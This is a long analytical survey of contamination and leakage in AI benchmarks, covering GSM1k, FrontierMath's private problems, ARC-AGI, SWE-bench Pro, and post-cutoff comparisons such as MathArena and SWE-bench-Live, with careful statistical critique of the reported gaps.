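Individual models' gaps depend a good deal on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math is the extreme case, solving 18.7% of GSM8K with one prompt and 76.0% with the other, so the lower score probably reflects trouble with the answer format. Most frontier models showed little or no gap, but the gap for an April 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0.5 points to 3.5 when the prompt changed. Mistral 7B's gap was 2.7 points with the standard prompt and 1.1 with the second. ConStat, which used other comparison sets, estimated that model's inflation on GSM8K at about 8 points.

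In a two-sided test, 17 models did significantly better on GSM8K with the standard prompt, while chance alone would produce one or two. The paper's p-values are one-sided, so more models look significant there. A strict correction for 63 tests leaves three: Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd and Llama 3 8B Instruct. Only Math-Shepherd also remains significant after this correction with the second prompt. Zhang and colleagues put more weight on families of models than on single results, and note that nearly every Phi and Mistral model did better on GSM8K. This is a reasonable way to read noisy data, but all the models answered the same 1,205 problems, so an unlucky selection of problems would affect a whole family at once.

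### Why strong models show little or no gap

The recall formula divides Yi-6B-Chat's gap of 8.0 points by the 64.3% of GSM1k problems the model failed, which gives an estimated recalled share of about 12%. Sampling error alone makes anything from about 7% to 18% plausible, and the estimate from the second prompt is 9%.

If a model that can solve 95% of such problems also recalled 12% of the answers, its score would rise by only 0.6 points. Detecting a gap that small would take about 18,000 problems in each set. GSM8K has only 8,500, and writing the private set at GSM1k's rate of roughly $150 per problem would cost $2.7 million. The lack of a measured gap for frontier models therefore does not show that they had never seen GSM8K.

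Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why frontier models show little sign of overfitting. The models may be good enough at arithmetic that seeing the test makes no difference, or their developers may have kept the test out of the training data more carefully. The researchers lean towards the first because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of overfitting, and it would be odd for Mistral to have cleaned the data for just one model. The results are compatible with this, since 12% recall at Mistral Large's level of accuracy would produce a gap of 1.8 points, smaller than the margin of error on its measured gap (close to 3 points).

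The models with large gaps could also solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on the public benchmark, but it still solved half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Such a gap means the public score was too high, but it doesn't mean the model was only reproducing memorised answers.

These percentages depend on the scoring method as well as on arithmetic. On Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, where people read the replies and picked out the final answer, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2% on GSM1k, against 82.4% under automatic scoring. Automatic scoring presumably missed correct answers on GSM8K too, so much of this error cancels in the gap between the two benchmarks. But the error is larger than any gap in the study, so even a slightly higher miss rate on one benchmark would noticeably change the gap.

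### Did the models with larger gaps know the test better?

If memorised test problems caused the gaps, models with larger gaps should also find the text of GSM8K more familiar. A language model gives each piece of text a probability based on what came before it. For a problem with *c* characters, made up of pieces *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, Zhang and colleagues calculated

(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

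and compared models on their average over the test set. A higher value means that the model is more likely to produce the problem word for word. Dividing by the number of characters makes the values comparable between models that split text into different pieces.

Models with larger gaps tended to have higher values, but the paper is inconsistent about how strong the link was. The abstract gives "Spearman's r² = 0.36", which would mean a rank correlation of 0.6. The main text gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, with a p-value of 0.03, which would make r² only 0.13. The main text is probably right, because Zhang and colleagues also report a Kendall's τ of 0.29. This alternative measure of rank correlation is usually about two thirds of Spearman's, so 0.29 fits a correlation of 0.36 better than one of 0.6. That makes the link real but modest. Some of it may not be due to leakage, since a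 model that is good at predicting school arithmetic in general will also assign higher probability to GSM8K's text.

Several models break the pattern:

- Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest likelihood of all and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet their gaps were nearly the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.
- Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps and a fairly low likelihood. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored individual steps of synthetic solutions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems, even if the problems themselves never appeared in the data.
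- The Llemma models had high likelihoods and almost no gap. Their developers published the training data and had found a handful of GSM8K problems in it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that leakage is probably only part of the cause. Developers may also have collected training material that resembled GSM8K, or saved many versions of a model during training and released the one that did best on the benchmark. Either practice could raise the GSM8K score of a model that had never seen a test problem. Results from the Llemma models also suggest that a small leak may have no measurable effect.

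Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, argues that imperfect matching between the two sets, or familiarity with GSM8K's style, would explain the gap just as well as memorisation. Braun proposes an easy check on the matching, which is to train a simple text classifier to tell GSM8K problems from GSM1k problems, without involving any of the models under test. If the classifier does no better than chance, the matching worked. If it does much better, every comparison between the two sets needs a caveat, and the features it relied on will show how the sets differ.

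### Retro-holdouts

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) had already required a replica to pass a check of this kind before it could be used. They call a replica a "retro-holdout" only if four statistical tests fail to distinguish it from the original. They built one for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and wrote it without using language models.

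They could not replicate all of TruthfulQA. Its makers had written many of the questions by trying drafts on a version of GPT-3 and discarding the ones it answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the filtering. Haimes and colleagues worked only with questions that had not gone through it, and only in the "Misconceptions" category. The replica passed all four tests:

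| Test | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy for three models older than TruthfulQA | 1.2 to 3.3 points | 0 |
| A small language model, BERT, learns to tell which set a question came from | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| People pick the one new question out of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
| Similarity in meaning within each set, compared with random reshuffles of both | p = 6.67% | p above 5% |

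Making a private replica hard to distinguish from the public benchmark can take several rounds of rewriting. Haimes and colleagues built tools to help with this, including one that highlights the words BERT used to tell the two sets apart.

They then ran 20 models on both sets. Some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they found large gaps in leading commercial models as well as in open ones. The type of question may explain part of this difference. A strong model can work out the price of guitar strings without having seen the problem, but it can't work out from first principles whether a popular belief is false, so having seen that kind of question should help even a strong model. For the same reason, the result is better evidence about recall of facts than about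 reasoning.

The four tests are less strict than they look, because a replica passes when a test fails to find a difference, and that is weak evidence when the set of questions is small. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy was 7 to 8 points, so the replica could be several points harder than the original. Haimes and colleagues tried to compensate for these models' weakness by giving them example questions and letting them choose more than one answer.

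They also tested GSM1k and found evidence that it is distinguishable from GSM8K. That counts against the claim that the two sets are interchangeable, and it shows the limits of the odd-one-out test, in which people had noticed almost no difference. But GSM1k is large enough that a statistical test can detect differences too small to matter, and a difference in wording may not necessarily make the problems harder.

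### Reasoning models and the release of GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k under the MIT licence, which allows free reuse, once three open models with separate origins had reached 95% on it or in June 2025, whichever came first. Scale AI retired its GSM1k leaderboard in January 2025, when only one open model on it, Llama 3.1 405B, had scored above 95% (95.6%). The problems are now public in Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with files dating from about March 2025. The dataset's licence field is blank, and in August 2026 Braun still described the set as "not redistributable at all".

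GSM1k is therefore now public, and any model trained since early 2025 may have had it in its training data. The retro-holdout for TruthfulQA has the same problem, since parts of it went online in January 2024.

The leaderboard listed no reasoning models, and no comparable replica study of them seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Another replica of GSM8K would probably reveal little, because good models now get nearly all of it right. In *VeRA* (2026), 16 models scored on average only 0.35 points higher on fresh variants of GSM8K problems than on the originals. A useful replica would have to match a benchmark that is still hard for reasoning models. Its writers would need more expertise than school arithmetic requires, and older models would be even less useful as controls.

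Braun advises benchmark makers to set aside a random part of the problems before publishing the rest. The two parts then differ only by chance, and nobody has to imitate the original benchmark years later.

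## Benchmarks that withhold part of their problems

FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and SWE-bench Pro all withhold some of their problems. The conclusions we can draw from comparing a model's scores on different parts of a benchmark depend on who has seen each part and how similar the parts are.

### Who owns FrontierMath and who has seen it

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released in November 2024. The problems range from hard undergraduate questions to research mathematics. A program checks the final answer, which is typically a large integer or a complicated expression, so that it is hard to guess. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, and in July 2025 Epoch added 50 research-level problems as Tier 4. Epoch published 12 of the 350 problems as samples and tested models on the rest (290 in Tiers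 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4).

Epoch keeps these problems from the public but not from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and got it only around the time OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. When Epoch published this explanation, it was still finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions.

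Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division that eventually applied to version 1:

| Part of version 1 | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

OpenAI has never received 20 of the Tier 4 problems in any form, so comparing scores on them with scores on the other 28 is close to an ordinary public–private comparison. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has every problem statement and lacks only the solutions to the 53 held-out problems. A developer could still have a model attempt a held-out problem hundreds of times and train it on the most common answer. A gap between scores on the held-out problems and the rest of Tiers 1–3 therefore measures, at most, what OpenAI's models gain from the solutions, and could miss any benefit from the statements.

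Epoch has said that OpenAI verbally agreed not to train on the FrontierMath material, and OpenAI has said that it did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't check either statement. A promise not to train on the problems also may not cover milder uses, such as choosing the version of a model that does best on them.

### OpenAI's models on the two parts

Epoch AI has published separate results for three of OpenAI's models. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* covers GPT-5.2 Pro, and *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers GPT-5 Pro. The GPT-5 Pro figures count problems solved in at least one of two runs. The last column of the table gives the p-value from Fisher's exact test, which suits small sets. Given the number of problems a model solved, the test calculates how often a random division of the problems would produce a result at least as uneven.

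| Model and part | OpenAI has the solution | Held out | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 points | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points | 0.07 |

The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction leakage would produce. If exposure caused all of it, the recall formula would imply that GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised about 18% of the solutions. But the standard error is 7.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to 25 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 53 held-out problems. The true gap would have to be about 21 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

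In Tier 4, the models did better on the problems OpenAI has never had. Leakage cannot explain that, but the 28 problems OpenAI has may be harder, or more of them may have contained mistakes. Chance is also possible, even with a p-value of 0.03. The result for GPT-5.4 Pro adds little independent support, because it answered the same 48 problems and OpenAI's models tend to solve the same ones. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, solved 11 of the 13 Tier 4 problems that any model had solved before it.

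GPT-5.4 Pro's Tier 4 result also shows that the choice of statistical method can change the conclusion when problem sets are small. The usual error-bar formula gives an interval of about −57 to −3 points for the difference, which excludes zero and would count as significant. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.07, and Epoch likewise reports the difference as not significant.

After the GPT-5.2 Pro run, Epoch correctly concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", but the result is also compatible with a leak. Suppose that a model of the same ability that had not seen any of the problems would solve half of the 20 held-out problems but only 10% of the other 28. GPT-5.2 Pro's 18% on those 28 would then include 8 points from exposure, even though it scored 32 points lower on them than on the held-out problems.

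Using other developers' models as a reference could settle this. Google, Anthropic and xAI have received neither part of Tier 4, and their recent models are close enough in ability to OpenAI's for the subtraction to make sense. If a Gemini model also did 30 points worse on the 28 problems, those problems would be harder, and OpenAI's models would show no sign of an advantage. If it did 40 points worse, a 10-point exposure effect would be plausible. Epoch tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Grok 4 Heavy and GPT-5 Pro on all 48 problems, but its post reports the two parts separately only for GPT-5 Pro.

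Total scores are a poor substitute for that breakdown. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% on version 1 of Tiers 1–3, compared with 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 36.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's lead could come from its access to the problems or from greater skill at mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that Anthropic's Claude models have tended to do worse at mathematics than expected from their general capabilities.

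The mathematics behind a private problem may also already be in print. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint. This resembles what Angulo and colleagues call acquired contamination, although Epoch's rules for those runs allowed models to look up papers. Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology, improvised a better check. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved his problem, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too.

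### Why OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 differed

When OpenAI announced o3, it reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, and Epoch's own evaluation later produced a lower one. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in both tests, and Epoch did not limit its evaluation to the held-out ones, so the difference between the scores does not show how much worse o3 does on problems OpenAI had not seen.

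Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible reasons. OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer or used a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. It may also have used the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, while Epoch used the 290 private problems in the February 2025 version. Any of these could change the score without leakage. The episode is evidence that developers' own scores need independent checks, but it cannot show whether o3 had memorised anything.

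### Errors in 42% of the problems

Epoch AI had known since the launch that some FrontierMath problems were faulty, but it badly underestimated how many. It first put the share at 7%, then allowed for 10% in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025). By then, models had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, and Epoch estimated that they would not pass 70% even with unlimited reruns. After subtracting the 10% for errors, it judged that about 20% of the problems were too hard for current models, though many of those were probably faulty.

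OpenAI noticed more errors than expected in the FrontierMath problems while testing its models, according to the Chinese technology news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026). Epoch AI then began an audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems and mathematicians reviewed them. Epoch disclosed in a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the screening had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

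The final count was higher, at 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Version 2, released on 12 June 2026, has 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 41 in Tier 4.

All the results in the table above come from version 1, so faulty problems could explain some of the gaps. Tier 4 had 19 faulty problems out of 50. Suppose 14 of them were among the 28 problems that OpenAI has and 5 were among the 20 that it doesn't. A model that solved half of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would then score 25% on the first group and about 38% on the second, even if the mathematics in both were equally difficult. Epoch could now recalculate the gaps on the corrected problems, but for version 2 it says only that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset, without giving the size of each group.

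The errors also offer a check for memorisation, because a model that had memorised the solutions would sometimes have reproduced a wrong answer from the old key and would lose credit for it after the correction. A model that solved the problems itself would gain credit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models on version 2 and that their ranking stayed similar. If OpenAI's models had owed much of their lead to the old key, they should have fallen in the ranking. This is only mild evidence against memorisation, because many of the faults may have been in the problem statements rather than the answers. A count of how often each model had matched a wrong answer in the old key would be more informative.

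The top score on the new version of FrontierMath belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026. Anthropic does not have the problems or their solutions, although its servers process the questions whenever Epoch tests a Claude model. A model can therefore score this high without the access that OpenAI has, which makes it much less plausible that high scores on FrontierMath depend on leaked solutions. OpenAI's models may still have benefited from them.

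Scores have since approached the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a Tier 4 score of 98% for the model of that name, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems. 量子位 reports that Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated in September 2026. When scores are this high, comparing seen and unseen problems can no longer reveal much about a model.

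Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. The questions are public, but a model whose training data ends before then cannot have learned a solution, because none existed. Models have to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Across further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved five in all, and it could not have recalled a published solution to any of them. The Erdős problems are far harder than the earlier FrontierMath problems, and translating a proof into Lean can be a large project in itself, so the low overall score does not mean that the earlier results came from memory.

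### ARC-AGI: three sets, and three versions of the test

ARC-AGI has had private tasks since 2019. Its first version, *ARC-AGI-1*, kept just 100 for its competitions. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that organisers had given participants about 10,000 scores on those tasks over four competitions. Each score gave an entrant some information about what worked, so repeated scoring could make the set a less reliable test. Withholding tasks stops systems from memorising them, but it does not guarantee that solving them takes much reasoning. The best entry of 2020 solved 20% of the tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, using variations of brute-force search through possible programs.

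The public and private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 were also not equally hard. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview version of o3 in December 2024, the model scored 82.8% on 400 public tasks and 75.7% on 100 semi-private ones, using the cheaper of two settings. The gap of about 7 points has a 95% interval from −2 to 16. At the more expensive setting, the scores were 91.5% and 87.5%. These differences could reflect a small leak of public tasks into the training data, easier public tasks, or luck.

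The foundation tried to make the ARC-AGI-2 sets comparable by testing the tasks on people. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets include only tasks that at least two people solved. If the sets are well calibrated, a system that has not overfitted should score about the same on each. However, the foundation calibrated them on people, and Recht and colleagues found images that were no harder for people but much harder for classifiers. Showing that the ARC-AGI-2 sets are equally hard for models would require a clean reference model, and early models were too weak to help. In May 2025, the best scored 3% on the semi-private set, and the benchmark's makers regard scores below 5% as mostly noise.

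Later systems score high enough for their public and semi-private results to be compared. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports that a single system scored 76.1% on the public evaluation set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. With 120 tasks in each set, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point gap runs from about −8 to 14 points, so the result is compatible with either no overfitting or substantial overfitting.

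The test conditions also differed in Land's comparison. He ran the public test himself, while the foundation verified the semi-private score under a rule that protects the problems by barring companies from retaining the data. The rule restricted how the system could generate and run code, which changed its costs and lowered its accuracy, widening the gap between the public and semi-private scores. The semi-private run cost $38.99 per task, about twice as much as the public run.

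*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, finds drops of 10–20% from public to private scores. That is larger than Land's gap, but only 13 of the 66 papers it covers report both scores. The papers also differ in how many attempts they allow, which tasks they use and whether they adapt the system during the test. The survey suggests that the missing results hide even larger drops. This may be true, since researchers have more reason to publish a good private score than a bad one, but the available papers cannot confirm it.

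The released o3, at its medium setting, scored 53% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on those of ARC-AGI-2. People sometimes confuse a drop like this with a drop from public to private tasks. Because both sets are semi-private, the 50-point fall mostly reflects harder tasks and is little evidence of whether o3 had memorised the public ones. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and Opus 4.8 reached 72% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

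### Signs that models know the benchmark

High semi-private scores rule out simple memorisation of the public tasks. But models may still have been trained heavily on similar tasks, and Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

The evidence comes from a model's written reasoning. ARC tasks store each coloured square as a digit, and the public website and papers show each digit as a particular colour. The foundation's test software sends only the digits and doesn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours, but the model used the correct colours for the digits in its reasoning. It must have learned these pairings in training, so its training data included material about the benchmark.

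The convention appears throughout the public tasks and the many discussions of them, so the model's use of it does not suggest that its training data included any private task. The model could have learned the convention from a few web pages or from thousands of imitation puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether developers targeted the benchmark deliberately.

Comparing public and private scores would mostly fail to reveal this kind of preparation, because practice raises both scores when the sets are alike. Chollet and colleagues call the result "knowledge overfitting". They still regard current reasoning models as a real advance, since the models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from their existing knowledge. But they doubt that a high score on a familiar type of puzzle predicts equal success on an unfamiliar one.

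In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. It has more private games than public ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the public games show the format but do not cover all the mechanics of the private games. Training on the public games should therefore help less.

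Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the public games being easier by design. This design makes the private score more informative but the gap between the scores almost meaningless, and a reader who didn't know about it could mistake the gap for a clear sign of leakage.

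Test conditions have had much larger effects than the choice of games. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 compare the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, and they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game:

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Changed settings or harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

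The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the other condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar change for Astra, an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves.

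These effects, of 25 and 37 points, come from changes on the same set of games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also gives a score of 7.8% for Sol, which appears to be its semi-private result and is less than 6 points below its 13.3% on the public games. If a tester used the standard harness for one set and OpenAI's settings for the other, the gap would mostly measure the harness.

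Astra's semi-private scores are still strong evidence against memorisation of the public games. The foundation had deliberately kept some game mechanics out of the public set, and every frontier model scored below 1% when the test launched (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). About six months later, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it described the rules of each unfamiliar game to itself in its own compact shorthand. Astra may have had extensive practice on similar games, but it could not have found the rules of the semi-private games in the public set.

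### SWE-bench Pro: different codebases in every set

SWE-bench Pro asks a model to fix bugs or add features in large software projects, and then runs tests on the modified code. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, designed it to resist leakage better than the original SWE-bench and its Verified version. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories, or codebases, in three groups:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | GPT-5 (high) | Claude Sonnet 4 |
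|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 startups' private projects | 15.7% | 9.1% |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source projects | no score yet | no score yet |

The open-source projects use copyleft licences, mostly the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the projects, but outsiders cannot check whether developers have avoided doing so. The commercial code is safer because the team bought access to it from startups and publishes only the scores, although testing a company's model still means sending it the tasks.

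On the commercial tasks, the two models that appear in both of the paper's results tables scored much lower, GPT-5 by 26 points and Sonnet 4 by 34. Chance cannot explain gaps this large. Treating tasks as independent gives a 95% interval of about 20 to 32 points for GPT-5's gap. But tasks from the same repository are related, and if they are as closely related as in SWE-bench Verified, the interval widens to about 17 to 35 points.

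Leakage could explain some of the gap, but the commercial tasks also come from a different kind of software. Startups' code may have less documentation, more unusual conventions or a different mix of programming languages, any of which could make it harder to change. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of navigating enterprise codebases.

Familiarity with a project can also raise a model's score, an effect that lies between leakage and difficulty. A model may have read an open-source project's manual, its users' questions and older versions of its code without having seen the benchmark task. A human programmer who knows a project well has the same advantage. A company that wants a model to work on its private code cannot count on that familiarity, so the commercial score is probably the better guide, whatever the cause of the gap.

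Comparing the two models does not separate these causes either. Under the bell-curve model of difficulty from Recht and colleagues, tasks hard enough to lower GPT-5's score from 41.8% to 15.7% would lower Sonnet 4's from 42.7% to about 16%, but Sonnet 4 scored 9.1%. Sonnet 4 may have benefited more from exposure to the public repositories, or it may be worse at whatever sets the startups' code apart. Neither model can serve as a baseline for the other, because both may have been exposed to the public repositories.

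The held-out set should allow a much fairer comparison. Deng and colleagues built it to mirror the public set, using open-source projects under the same kind of licence, and have held it back to test for overfitting later. If a future model does much better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, the obvious explanation will no longer be that the two sets contain different kinds of software.

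Even so, the held-out tasks come from code that anyone can download, so a model may have seen the original fixes for either set, as with SWE-bench Verified. Comparing the two sets could show whether a model was trained on the published benchmark, including its rewritten task descriptions, but not whether it remembers the underlying code. Only the commercial set guards against such memory, and it differs from the public set in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect.

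Having so few repositories also makes it harder to detect a gap between public and held-out scores. If all the tasks were independent, 731 public and 858 held-out tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points for a model that solves around 42%. But the tasks come from only 11 public and 12 held-out repositories. If tasks from the same repository are as correlated as in SWE-bench Verified, the gap would have to be about 13 points to have the same chance of being detected. Adding tasks from new repositories would therefore improve the test much more than adding tasks from the same ones.

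## Newer problems and altered problems as substitutes

Most benchmarks have neither a withheld part nor a private replica like GSM1k. Testers can instead use similar problems that appeared after the model's training cutoff, or alter the published problems so that a remembered answer is no longer correct. Both options are much cheaper than paying people to write a private set. But newer problems may differ from older ones in more than their date, and altering a problem can make it harder as well as less familiar.

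### Problems from after the training cutoff

The best-known comparison of old and new problems, and one of the smallest, dates from March 2023. Just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the engineer Horace He tried the model on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved 10 out of 10 from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. If the date made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 90,000 tries, so twenty problems were enough to show a difference. A gradual increase in difficulty is also unlikely to explain a fall from ten to none among the easiest problems.

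The gap was so large partly because GPT-4 was bad at new problems. As the recall formula implies, the same leak would produce a much smaller gap in a current model that can solve most easy contest problems.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of comparison into a growing benchmark. It collects programming contest problems and records when each one appeared, so a tester can select only those that appeared after a model's cutoff.

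The dates also help distinguish leakage from changes in difficulty. Suppose one model's training data ends in March and another's in September. If the contests became harder in April, both models should do worse from April onwards. If leakage had instead raised their earlier scores, the first model's scores should drop in April and the second's in October.

Testing a model on problems newer than its training data only works if the dates are right. A developer may announce when its web collection ends, then add newer material during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A problem can also be older than its publication date if its author adapted it from something already online. Problems that were new to one model may be in the training data of the next, so testers need fresh ones for every generation.

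### Mathematics competitions from 2024 and 2025

Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year, and their organisers check that the problems are original. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, usually between a few hours and a few days after a competition ended. Companies therefore had very little time to add the problems to their training data.

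They also looked for leakage by comparing scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American competitions, AIME and HMMT. Difficulty can vary from year to year, so they used the human contestants as a baseline. Suppose contestants at a certain percentile solved 65% of the problems in 2024 and 60% in 2025. A model that scores 60% on the 2025 edition should then score about 65% on the 2024 edition, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the older problems. ConStat pairs scores by rank in a similar way, but uses other models instead of people.

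Many models beat this prediction on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model, beat it by about 40. The gap was much smaller on HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues attribute this to HMMT being less prominent and therefore less likely to be in training data.

An edition of either competition has only 30 problems, though. If a model solves about half of them and difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, chance could move the difference between two editions by about 18 points in either direction, even with four answers per problem. QwQ's result is far outside that range, but an excess of 10 or 15 points in a single model is within it. Many models show the same excess, but this adds only a little evidence because they all answered the same 60 problems. If the 2025 edition happened to contain a few problems that were awkward for models but not for people,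 every model would look contaminated. The HMMT comparison makes leakage the more likely explanation, but the human baseline can't rule out a chance difference of this kind between the problem sets.

Balunovic and colleagues count each of a model's four answers to a problem as an independent observation, which gives GPT-5 a published margin of error of ±2.4 points across 130 problems. But the margin could be as wide as ±4.9 points as an estimate of how the model would do on other problems of this kind.

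Recycled problems can cause the opposite error by hiding a leak. A web search found close relatives of 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and 1 of the 30 in HMMT 2025. A model that could solve half the AIME problems unaided and recalled the answers to all eight recycled ones would score about 63% on the supposedly unseen test. Its score on the older edition would then look less inflated than it was. Balunovic and colleagues found that the recycled problems were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results, which is plausible, since a strong model would have solved them anyway.

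Leakage also doesn't explain most of the progress on these competitions. Models released before September 2024 scored below 10% on HMMT 2025, and scores rose sharply with o1, a reasoning model released before the competition. In the published results, GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 88.3% on HMMT 2025, compared with 84.4% and 66.8% for the top 1% of human contestants. But GPT-5 came out about six months after both competitions, so its training data, unlike o1's, could have included the problems. MathArena's leaderboard marks such cases with a warning.

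### New bugs for coding agents

A similar comparison for software shows a much larger drop. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, a set of real bugs and feature requests that they planned to update every month. An automated system finds the tasks on GitHub, sets up each project and checks that the human fix works. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, all from issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025.

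The best combination of model and agent software in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands, solved 19.25% of these tasks. Leaderboard scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 60% at the time, but many of those systems had made far more attempts per task. When Zhang, He and colleagues ran the same combination on SWE-bench Verified with the same settings, it solved 43.2%. Matching the settings removed more than a third of the apparent gap, but the remaining difference of about 24 points is far larger than chance would produce.

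One possible cause is that the model had learned the repositories in the older benchmark. The new set includes 216 tasks from eight of those repositories, and the agent solved 22.96% of them, compared with 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from other projects. Zhang, He and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the old repositories, especially because those are larger and should be harder. But the 95% interval for the 4-point difference runs from about −2 to 10 points, even if we treat the tasks as independent.

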